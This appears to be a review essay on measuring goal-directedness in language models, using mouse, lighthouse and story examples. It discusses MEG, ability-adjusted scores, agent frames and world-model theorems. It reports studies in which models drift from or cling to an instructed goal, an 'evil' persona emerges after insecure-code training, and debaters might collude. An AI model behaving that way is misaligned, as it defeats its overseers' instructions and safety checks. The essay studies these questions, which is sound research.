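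They then used a small neural network to search for whichever utility function best predicted the same behaviour, and the scores stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal was. The programs had all headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their moves better than the one they were optimising. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the goal someone gave it.

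### A seeker and an avoider in one network

In a text version of the mouse's choice, a program describes a corridor with cheese at one end, and a language model writes which way a character walks. In some contexts the character is Pip, who always walks to the cheese, and in others it is Tam, who hates the smell and always walks away. What is the network's score for the cheese?

A utility function that depends only on the cheese is the same for Pip and Tam, so the model policies are too. The best of these policies walks to the cheese with probability w in every context, where w is the share of contexts that feature Pip. The score is then ln 2 − H(w).

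| Share of contexts with Pip | Score for the cheese | Score for the cheese and the name together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When Pip and Tam are equally common, the network scores the same as a coin flip. When Pip appears in 90% of contexts, the network scores 0.37, although neither character has changed. It would also score 0.37 if Tam appeared in 90% of contexts, because consistent avoidance raises the score as much as consistent pursuit.

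The last column adds the character's name to the target, the set of variables that the utility function can depend on. Utility can then be higher with cheese for Pip and without it for Tam. Each context has one best move, the network always makes it, and the score is 0.69 whatever the mix of characters. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that the goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions shows fully only if the target includes the instruction. The gap between the two columns equals the information that the name gives about whether the character will get the cheese. It is largest when the characters are equally common and disappears when only Pip appears.

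A score for the network across all contexts therefore depends on the mix of prompts, unless the target includes whatever distinguishes the characters. Each character's own score doesn't depend on the mix. No mix is neutral. A company's ordinary traffic elicits the Assistant nearly every time, so a score based on that traffic would mostly describe the Assistant. Post-training could also raise the network's score just by making one character more common. Someone who measured only the network might conclude that training had created a goal even if it had only made Tam rare.

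Researchers who infer goals from demonstrations face a similar problem. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) groups demonstrations into clusters with different rewards, and suggests that the clusters may indicate a missing feature that would explain all the demonstrations better. For Pip and Tam, that feature is the name. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead fits a mixture of maximum entropy models, one per intention, and infers the number of intentions from unlabelled demonstrations.

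Adding variables to a target never lowers the score, and it can make a fixed habit count as goal-directed. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for the cheese. If the target also includes where the cheese was, a utility function can value getting cheese on the left and missing cheese on the right. Turning left is then always best, and the mouse scores 0.69. With enough of the context in the target, any deterministic rule gets the highest possible score. An observer should therefore have a reason for including the name, and preferably choose the target before seeing the moves.

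### The text and the prediction score as targets

The most inclusive target is the text that the language model outputs. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards this text would not be very insightful, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. The measurement is no more useful for a network that samples its tokens at random.

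Let the utility of each possible next token be ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives it in that context. With β = 1, the model policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(ln p) = p, so it is identical to the network. No other policy can predict the network's tokens better on average, because they are drawn from these same probabilities. The score per token is therefore ln V − H, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the network's average entropy in nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an average entropy of 1 nat, the score is 10.8 − 1 = 9.8.

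The score measures only how predictable the text is, so a network that output the alphabet forever would get the maximum of 10.8. The utility function is as complicated as the network, and it has the same fault as the reward function Armstrong and Mindermann constructed, which rewards a system for whatever it was going to do anyway.

The text does have one use as a target, because its score is an upper bound on the scores of other targets. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. They conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. A chatbot affects the world only through its text, so no outcome can have a higher score than the whole transcript, including the prompt. When Pip and Tam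 are equally common, their moves reach this upper bound of 0.69, while the cheese scores 0. The network is then regular only in which character does what, not in how often the cheese gets eaten.

Pretraining suggests another target, the prediction score. Whether a network is goal-directed towards it depends on what counts as the network's decision. If the decision is the token that the network's program draws during a chat, there is no human text to compare it with, so nobody computes a prediction score. The token can't affect a score that isn't computed, so MEG is zero by the third property. An observer could instead score the token by the network's own probability for it, but that is the utility function from the previous calculation, so MEG is again 9.8.

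When the network reads a passage of human writing, its decision could be the probabilities it reports for the next word. Suppose the next word is "up" in 75% of such passages and "down" in the rest, and the network can report a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of "up". If each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word, the average scores for these three reports would be −1.11, −0.69 and −0.56. A network that always reports 75% makes the single best choice and gets the highest possible MEG, ln 3 or 1.10. It can do equally well on passages about Pip and passages about Tam, with a target that contains no names.

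So a well-trained predictor scores highly across all contexts for at least one target. But this is weak evidence that the network has prediction as a goal, because a printed table of the right word frequencies would get the same score. MEG measures how well a goal fits behaviour under one set of conditions, and the outputs of both the table and the frozen network would stay the same if someone changed the rule for scoring predictions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that applying MEG to behaviour under interventions, as in the causal definition, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit.

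### Performance compared with ability

MEG gives the same score to a mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that can't be bothered. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate lack of ability from lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance).

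A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is perfect, it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

The difficulty is finding out what a system's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break down into smaller ones, and tested language models on the parts separately. The models worked in a simulated world of blocks 5 to 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%.

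| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The three above, and building a given pair of towers |
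| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

For Information Gathering, they first recorded each model's errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those towers is the height the model's abilities allow. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. In an invented example, a model whose errors would limit it to 16.8 reaches 16.2, so its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

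Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

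Longer contexts did not explain most of this shortfall. When the researchers led Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better after a prompt to "really go for it" and worse after one saying its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach its full ability.

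In the online discussion *GDM paper*, one commenter put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and called the measure mostly saturated. If so, the measure's tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed.

Models still fall short on longer tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a set number of items in a software project, each fairly easy to find. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 solved many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

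Much of this apparent lack of persistence may be due to poor record-keeping. In one of the study's simpler set-ups, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30.6% of tasks on its own and in 69.4% when a separate program kept track of what it had already submitted and searched. On another set of tasks, the models never succeeded when they were only prevented from stopping early, but had success rates of 25–50% when their unfinished work was also tracked. Everitt and colleagues' formula would count the original shortfall as low goal-directedness, because the models could do each part of the task. It can't distinguish a system that doesn't try from one that loses track of its progress, unless the researchers also measure the ability to keep track.

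### The network, or the network in a context?

Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks. They took this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, which would make it a property of the network across all contexts. But every test gave the goal in the prompt and addressed the model as an agent in an interactive environment, so they measured the network in one kind of context, or equally the character it plays there. They also say that the method covers only the goal in the prompt, not goals a model may have acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short.

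The formula gives Pip +1 and Tam −1, since Tam finds the cheese and then avoids it. If Pip appears in 90% of contexts, the network as a whole gets (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and with equal shares it gets 0. The minus sign is an improvement on MEG, but the network's score still depends on how often each character appears. The formula also combines two candidates for the agent, the network and the character. An ability that shows up in at least one context belongs to the network, but its use depends on which character the context produces. A lazy character played by a skilled network would get a low score, and the score alone wouldn't show which of the two was responsible.

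Later experiments show how much the context matters. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a stock-trading simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models drift from their instructions. The system prompt told the models to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the profit goal. The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, generally moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it.

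In another test, researchers had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched.

The weights were the same with and without the inherited history, so a score for pursuing profit describes the network in a particular context, not the network alone. The history may work like Pip's or Tam's name, by showing the network what sort of trader has been making the decisions. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a model might also copy earlier moves without representing any trader. GPT-5.1's steadiness suggests that some networks pursue the instructed goal across a wider range of contexts than others, which is perhaps the nearest thing here to goal-directedness in the network itself.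 Evidence from inside the network also suggests that goals depend on context. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose that a model writing code frequently works out its current sub-goal afresh from the text.

A score can also miss a target that nobody thought to include. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress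 in games. Measuring only how well it reached the goal square would not have revealed this tendency to move towards the key.

Not every wrong move shows a competing goal, though. In the researchers' ordinary mazes, an average of 57.9% of wrong moves would have been right according to a map they decoded from the model's internal activity.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objection

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, some of which are stronger objections to MEG than others.

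If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, and MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that wandering at random then looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. They argue that zero is also the highest score available in this world, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The scores are equal, but a score of zero means that the behaviour shows no evidence of the goal, so this case doesn't show that the definition is too permissive.

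The example also shows that MEG can miss goal-directedness, since even a mouse that searches desperately for cheese scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept this. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides for goal-directedness, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter could test this mouse by putting the cheese back.

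Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether a stone in the mouse's place craves cheese, since it can't move and staying still is therefore the best it can do. The stone has only one possible action, so its highest possible score is ln 1, which is zero. They grant that MEG may already deal with this case. They think it is less clear what happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy achieves the same utility. The most random policy is a coin toss, so the score is again zero. One might still say that the mouse's choice affects the outcome, because it leads to different paths. If the utility function also depends on the path, the score can be positive, but only because of the path.

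Everitt and colleagues' method gives no score for the stone or the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might handle both by taking ability into account. In both cases, the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse's goal could be to get this piece of cheese, to get any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each of these is a different target. MacDermott and colleagues list the same weakness among their limitations, because the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses and how many values each can take.

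An experiment can settle some of these questions. Suppose each trial offers cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and the cheese is cheddar in half the trials and brie in the other half. One mouse always takes the cheese, while another always takes cheddar but picks a side at random when the cheese is brie.

| | Score for "any cheese" | Score for "cheddar" |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that takes any cheese | 0.69 | 0.35 |
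| Mouse that takes only cheddar reliably | 0.13 | 0.35 |

"Any cheese" is the better description of the target for the mouse that takes any cheese, and "cheddar" is better for the mouse that is reliable only with cheddar. If the trials had offered only cheddar, both mice would have scored 0.69 for both targets, and no calculation could have told them apart. Varying the trials therefore lets us answer a question about granularity once someone has asked it, but it doesn't give us a complete list of such questions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the list has no natural end.

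They also argue that the method breaks down when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer can avoid this by treating one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's surroundings, but the score then holds only against that opponent. This restriction matters for a chatbot because its users adjust to what it writes.

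In one sense, MEG's inventors already agree that a score shows only fit, since they base their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. But the fit depends on the system as well as on the observer. With the same variables and trials, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19 and one that chooses at random scores 0, and the observer's point of view can't reverse that order. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the measures are not fundamentally misguided. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions openly and to use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals to look for.

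The choice of assumptions is unusually important for language models. From the same transcripts, one researcher can correctly calculate 0 by measuring the network's score for cheese, while another can correctly calculate 0.69 by including the character's name. Even if both include the name, MEG can't show whether the goals belong to the characters or to the network, just as agent-versus-device inference couldn't for Edda and Corin.

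## How many agents there are when many characters share one network

Applying the causal definition starts with listing variables, just as calculating MEG starts with choosing a target. Kenton and colleagues used the thermometer to show that this list determines which variables count as decisions and which as goals. If the list for the lighthouse game omits the lever, for example, the lamp becomes a decision made for the sake of the ships. Kenton and colleagues add that a coarser or finer description may affect whether the method finds any agents.

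A researcher could list each character's moves in a story separately, group them together, or list only tokens. The story has no equivalent of a mouse's body to suggest where one agent ends and another begins.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem affects every definition of agency. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition holds only relative to some prior choice, so agency, which requires all four, does too. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

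The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice can change quantities such as the best policy. The same choice arises for a language model, because the program that draws tokens at random could be inside or outside the boundary.

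A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues draw this distinction in general using the causal definition, whose results depend on which variables are listed.

The outputs of any system are consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Observers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

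Edda's network applies a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs. That rule is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

One might object that choosing a boundary only settles which system the question is about. A person and a person with a stick naturally have different properties, and likewise "Is Edda an agent?" and "Is the network an agent?" may be different questions. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

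Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that each condition requires a choice, but they also call the choices arbitrary. That is a stronger claim, because having to choose doesn't make every choice equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

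A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but an exact rule converts its speed relative to the ground into its speed relative to a passing car, so two observers can check that their measurements agree. Agency would need a similar way to check whether a description with one agent is compatible with a description with two.

### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues give an example that needs such a check. In a common reinforcement learning design, one part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, chooses an action. The actor's goal is to choose the action the critic rates highest, while the critic's goal is to predict accurately.

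As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two buttons and a door. The left button opens the door with probability 0.2 and the right button with probability 0.8. A reward arrives with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. An accurate critic predicts a reward probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left button and 0.74 for the right, so the actor presses the right button.

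Suppose an engineer swaps the wires. To test the actor alone, experimenters have to hold the critic's predictions fixed, and the actor then keeps pressing right. Only the critic responds to the wiring. The algorithms therefore identify two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. Neither has the reward itself as its goal.

A modeller who lists only the button, the door and the reward leaves out the critic and so cannot hold it fixed. After the swap, the critic updates its predictions, and the system switches from right to left. The algorithms then identify one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both this description and the one that includes the critic as accurate. They reject a graph in which the critic is an agent and the actor is a passive mechanism, because it implies that the system has no incentive to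 influence the door or the reward.

The lighthouse game could have the same structure. Suppose a lookout called Tove rates how likely each lever position is to light the lamp. Tove wants only to give accurate ratings, and Edda wants only to choose the position that Tove rates higher. If the list includes Tove's ratings, there are two agents, and neither wants the lamp lit for its own sake. Without those ratings on the list, there is only one agent, which does want the lamp lit for its own sake. This is true whether one network writes both characters or each has its own, because the networks are not on the list.

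### Two players with one goal

The algorithms can also merge agents by mistake. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot that share a goal only the person knows, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Each acts twice, and their actions affect a single utility variable. Algorithm 1 draws the arrows correctly, but terminal arrows connect all four actions to that utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns them to a single agent.

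Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the error. As a possible remedy, they suggest checking whether the decision rules depend on one another in a circle, which shouldn't happen within a single agent that remembers enough.

Suppose Edda works the lever while a second keeper, Bram, fills the oil tank, and Corin, the wrecker, can close the shutters. The number of agents that Algorithm 2 finds depends on how the modeller represents what the three of them want.

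| Characters | What they want, as the graph shows it | Agents found |
|---|---|---|
| Edda and Bram | A lit lamp | one |
| Edda and Bram | Separate wages for each lit night | two |
| Edda and Corin | Edda's wage for lit nights, Corin's for dark ones | two |
| Edda and Corin | The state of the lamp, lit or dark | one |

Characters that share a goal merge and characters with opposite goals separate, but only if the graph has one utility variable for each goal. The last row is wrong, since Edda and Corin are opponents. The error arises because both characters' decision rules respond to the same variable, and a terminal arrow doesn't show which state of the lamp each prefers. The revised definition by Jørgensen and colleagues avoids this by treating a utility as a function. Edda is then an agent for a function that is higher when the lamp is lit, and Corin for one that is higher when it is dark.

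The four results would be the same whether one network wrote both characters, two networks wrote one each, or two people typed the moves, so they can't be used to tell how many networks there are.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also propose a stricter test for merging, which supplies part of the missing conversion rule. It starts from a detailed model, in which each member of a group has a decision of its own, and a coarse model, in which a single variable holds the group's joint action. One function, τ, translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and another, ω, does the same for interventions. The coarse model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

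P(τ(V) under y) = P(V* under ω(y)),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the coarse one. If more than one outcome is possible, both models must allow the same ones. The group is one agent if, in a valid coarse model, its joint action is always one that someone rationally pursuing a single goal could choose.

The actor and critic pass the test, because Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent and two-agent models produce the same action for any wiring and any reward probabilities. Leaving out the critic therefore loses no information about the button, the door or the reward.

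However, sharing a goal is not enough to pass. In their counterexample, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. For example, suppose Edda and Bram must each choose a fuel for a lamp without consulting the other. The lamp burns for one hour if both choose whale oil, for two if both choose paraffin, and not at all if they differ.

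If Edda and Bram each make the best reply to the other's choice, they can settle on either fuel, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick paraffin. The one-agent model therefore rules out an outcome that can happen, so Edda and Bram are not a collective agent. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose paraffin and they count as one agent.

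Whether characters count as one agent therefore depends on how they reason about one another. Jørgensen and colleagues note that different notions of rationality may be especially relevant for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves. If one network writes both keepers, each might expect the other to reason the same way and choose paraffin, but identical weights could also lead both to choose whale oil, the worse match. An experimenter could run many games with different fuels and see whether the pair ever settles on the worse one.

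Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

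| How each country decides | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit, with payments that make honesty the best policy | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The one-agent description is provably exact under the first system, so the median-vote result is more informative. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6% under the median vote but made predictions 9.3% worse under the random dictator.

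Under a random dictator, a country acts like an agent in any single vote because it does what one person wants, but a different person decides each time. A network that draws a character at random for each conversation would resemble such a country. Every transcript would show a character pursuing a goal, but we couldn't predict the next transcript from any single goal.

### The cast of a story

Suppose a story has two main characters, Inspector Varga, who wants the culprit caught, and Lenz, who wants to get away. When a waiter leaves the kitchen door unlocked, Varga posts a constable there, and Lenz looks for another way out. If the cast were a single agent that wanted an arrest, Lenz would walk into the constable, and if it wanted an escape, Varga would leave the door unguarded. Neither goal predicts what both characters do, so the cast is not a collective agent with either goal.

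A goal about the story might fit the characters' moves better, since an author who wanted a tense chase would make both characters move as they do. To test this, an experimenter could change what makes the story successful without changing the characters' situation, for instance by announcing that readers want an arrest by page three. If Lenz then began making out-of-character mistakes, the joint moves would serve a goal that neither character has. That would be evidence of a collective agent, but it wouldn't show that the goal belonged to the network, because a team of human writers taking turns could respond to the announcement the same way.

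We can think of the network across all contexts as the largest possible cast, which includes every character it ever writes. This cast is one agent only if a single goal predicts all the characters' actions under every intervention that the model covers.

The question matters in practice for debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that proofs ruling out collective agency could provide some assurance against collusion, but they offer this as a research direction and have not tested it on language models.

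### What philosophers think has the goals

Keeling and Street distinguish two readings of a character's apparent beliefs and desires. The pragmatic reading is that treating the character as if it had them is useful. The realist reading, which adopts Dennett's stronger claim about the intentional stance, is that the character really has them. Both predict the same behaviour, so no behavioural test can decide between them.

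Tests could still refute the realist reading, because it requires the character's mind to be part of the best available description. The queen and the bard in the Dungeons and Dragons game fail this requirement, partly because the players' minds better explain what happens when the pretence breaks down. If Roberta does something wildly out of character for the queen, Callum may stop playing the bard to discuss the rules. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the players' minds would be a goal of the network that predicted the chatbot's behaviour both in and out of character.

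Keeling and Street give two reasons to doubt that the network has such a goal. The first is that many copies of a network, or several different networks, may contribute to one conversation. This reason is weak by their own standards. They argue against Birch that swapping one copy for a functional duplicate leaves the character intact, and if so, duplicates could also share a network's goal. The second, better reason is Marks and colleagues' observation that, outside dialogues, post-trained networks behave much like pretrained ones and produce text that no set of wishes explains. But they observed this in only a few kinds of text and did not regard their experiments as decisive.

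Keeling and Street also argue that characters are more than projections by the user. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If his brother joined him and each separately guessed at Wilson's wishes, nothing the ball did would bring their guesses together. But a chatbot's replies can correct two users' guesses and bring them closer. Keeling and Street grant that some characters are too simple to need a mind to explain them. When a user types "You are a pirate" and gets stock pirate talk, the instruction and the network's training to predict text may explain the reply as well as a mind would. In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, a short rule would explain the pirate's replies as well as a goal would, so the test would give little support to calling the pirate an agent.

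Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use evidence from inside networks to propose three candidates. The virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The model-persona is the set of mechanisms in a network that produce a persona wherever it appears. On this last view, a single Assistant could be in thousands of conversations at once.

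They use "persona" to mean a stable profile of values and traits that recurs across contexts, which is narrower than a character. They find some evidence for three personas: the Assistant, an "evil" persona that emerges after training on insecure code, and "Aura", which claims to be conscious. Many other characters may be shallow roles. An Assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a network pushed deeply into being Voldemort does not. By this standard, Edda and Corin are probably two roles the Assistant plays, and a test that found two agents would count too many minds. A researcher could check this by making each character's goal depend on something the Assistant refuses to do. If both characters stopped at the same point, the researcher would need to know about the Assistant as well as the character to predict either one.

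Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on what keeps a persona going. They gave a Qwen network a conversation in which it had become a character called Aura. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored internal results from the network's own earlier turns towards the Assistant character. They asked the network who it was ten times with this change and ten times without it. It always answered that it was a language model with the change and a ghost in the machine without it. The character therefore depends on more than the visible text, although in normal use the same network would compute the same internal results from that text.

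The positions differ in what they need formal tests to show.

| Position | What has the goal | What tests would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic reading | Nothing, strictly speaking | A goal for the character is useful for prediction |
| Realist reading | The character in a conversation | The character's goal predicts better, for its complexity, than a short rule or a goal of the network |
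| Virtual instance | The network running in one conversation | One goal still fits after the persona changes |
| Instance-persona | Part of one conversation | The goal changes when the persona does |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind a persona | A goal inferred from the persona in some conversations predicts it in others |

Passing would not prove any of the last three positions. A person's goals can change completely after a brain injury, so a change of goals doesn't necessarily mean a different individual. Two conversations can also share a goal without being one mind, just as two people can both love chess. Beckmann and Butlin recognise both difficulties and don't choose among their candidates. They add that two conversations with Aura share no memories and may lead it to believe contradictory things.

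### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Perhaps, then, there is no fact about how many agents a language model contains. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be correct, and report a proposal by Jones and colleagues to count language models at different levels in different contexts. This seems right for the actor and critic, since "one agent" and "two agents" are both accurate and neither is more correct than the other.

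But much else doesn't depend on which frame the modeller chooses, including how well each frame predicts the system's behaviour. When the engineer swaps the wires, the system ends up pressing the left button, as both accurate descriptions predict. The graph with a passive actor gets the system's incentives wrong, even if it looks natural. Treating a country as an agent works well with a median vote and badly with a random dictator, because the voting systems differ.

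How well a frame predicts also depends on what someone wants to know. The Assistant's goals may be enough to predict a chatbot's next reply in an ordinary conversation. A company that runs millions of conversations also needs to know when the network will switch from the Assistant to another persona. A description of the Assistant alone doesn't cover that, so the company needs a frame that includes whatever causes the switch, even if nothing in that frame turns out to be an agent.

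"Edda wants the lamp lit" and "the network running this game wants the lamp lit" make the same predictions, so a researcher can't use predictive success to choose between these frames. Choosing would require an intervention that changes the network or the character but not both.

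## What has to be inside a network whose characters adapt

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. Two theorems show that if a system keeps choosing well while its world or its task changes, its policy must contain a model of how that world works.

### One goal in many altered worlds

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision. Its utility is a known function of that decision and some variables in the environment. Experimenters alter the environment with local interventions, which fix a variable or transform its values without reference to any other variable, and with random mixtures of these. They tell the agent which intervention they made but don't let it retrain. The agent's regret is the difference in average utility between the best possible policy and its own.

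Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is at most δ under every such alteration, an observer who knows the agent's policy and the utility function can work out approximately which environment variables cause which others and with what probabilities. The resulting model covers every variable that affects the utility, including ones the agent never sees. For small δ, the possible error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and at zero regret the model is exact.

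The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change any environment variable that affects the utility, and that no single policy is best in every environment. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments and can fail in finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

Edda's lever breaks the first assumption because it changes the lamp. But suppose Edda also has to decide whether to hang out a storm flag, which has no effect on the weather. The utility is 1 if the flag is up on a stormy night or down on a calm one, and 0 otherwise. Low air pressure brings a storm with probability 0.8, and high pressure with probability 0.1.

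To recover the 0.8 chance of a storm under low pressure, experimenters force the pressure low with probability q and let the weather follow. Otherwise they force a calm night. Edda knows q but not which of the two happened. The chance of a storm is 0.8q, so hanging the flag is the better choice once q exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees Edda switch at that point can calculate 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. Next, the experimenters force high pressure with probability q and a storm otherwise. Edda now switches at a q of about 0.556, from which the observer can calculate the 0.1 chance of a storm under high pressure. The two probabilities differ, so pressure affects storms. In a third series, the experimenters leave the pressure alone, and the observer can work out from the switching point how often it is low.

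If Edda's regret can be as high as 0.05, either choice is possible whenever their average utilities differ by no more than 0.05. The switch could then come anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, and the observer's estimate would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt used this kind of procedure to recover causal models from the choices of simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments.

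### Many goals in one world

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers policies that receive a goal as an input. It keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see all of it, and that every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

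The term "world model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, from simulators to programs that generate video. Here it means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability of such a step, the policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

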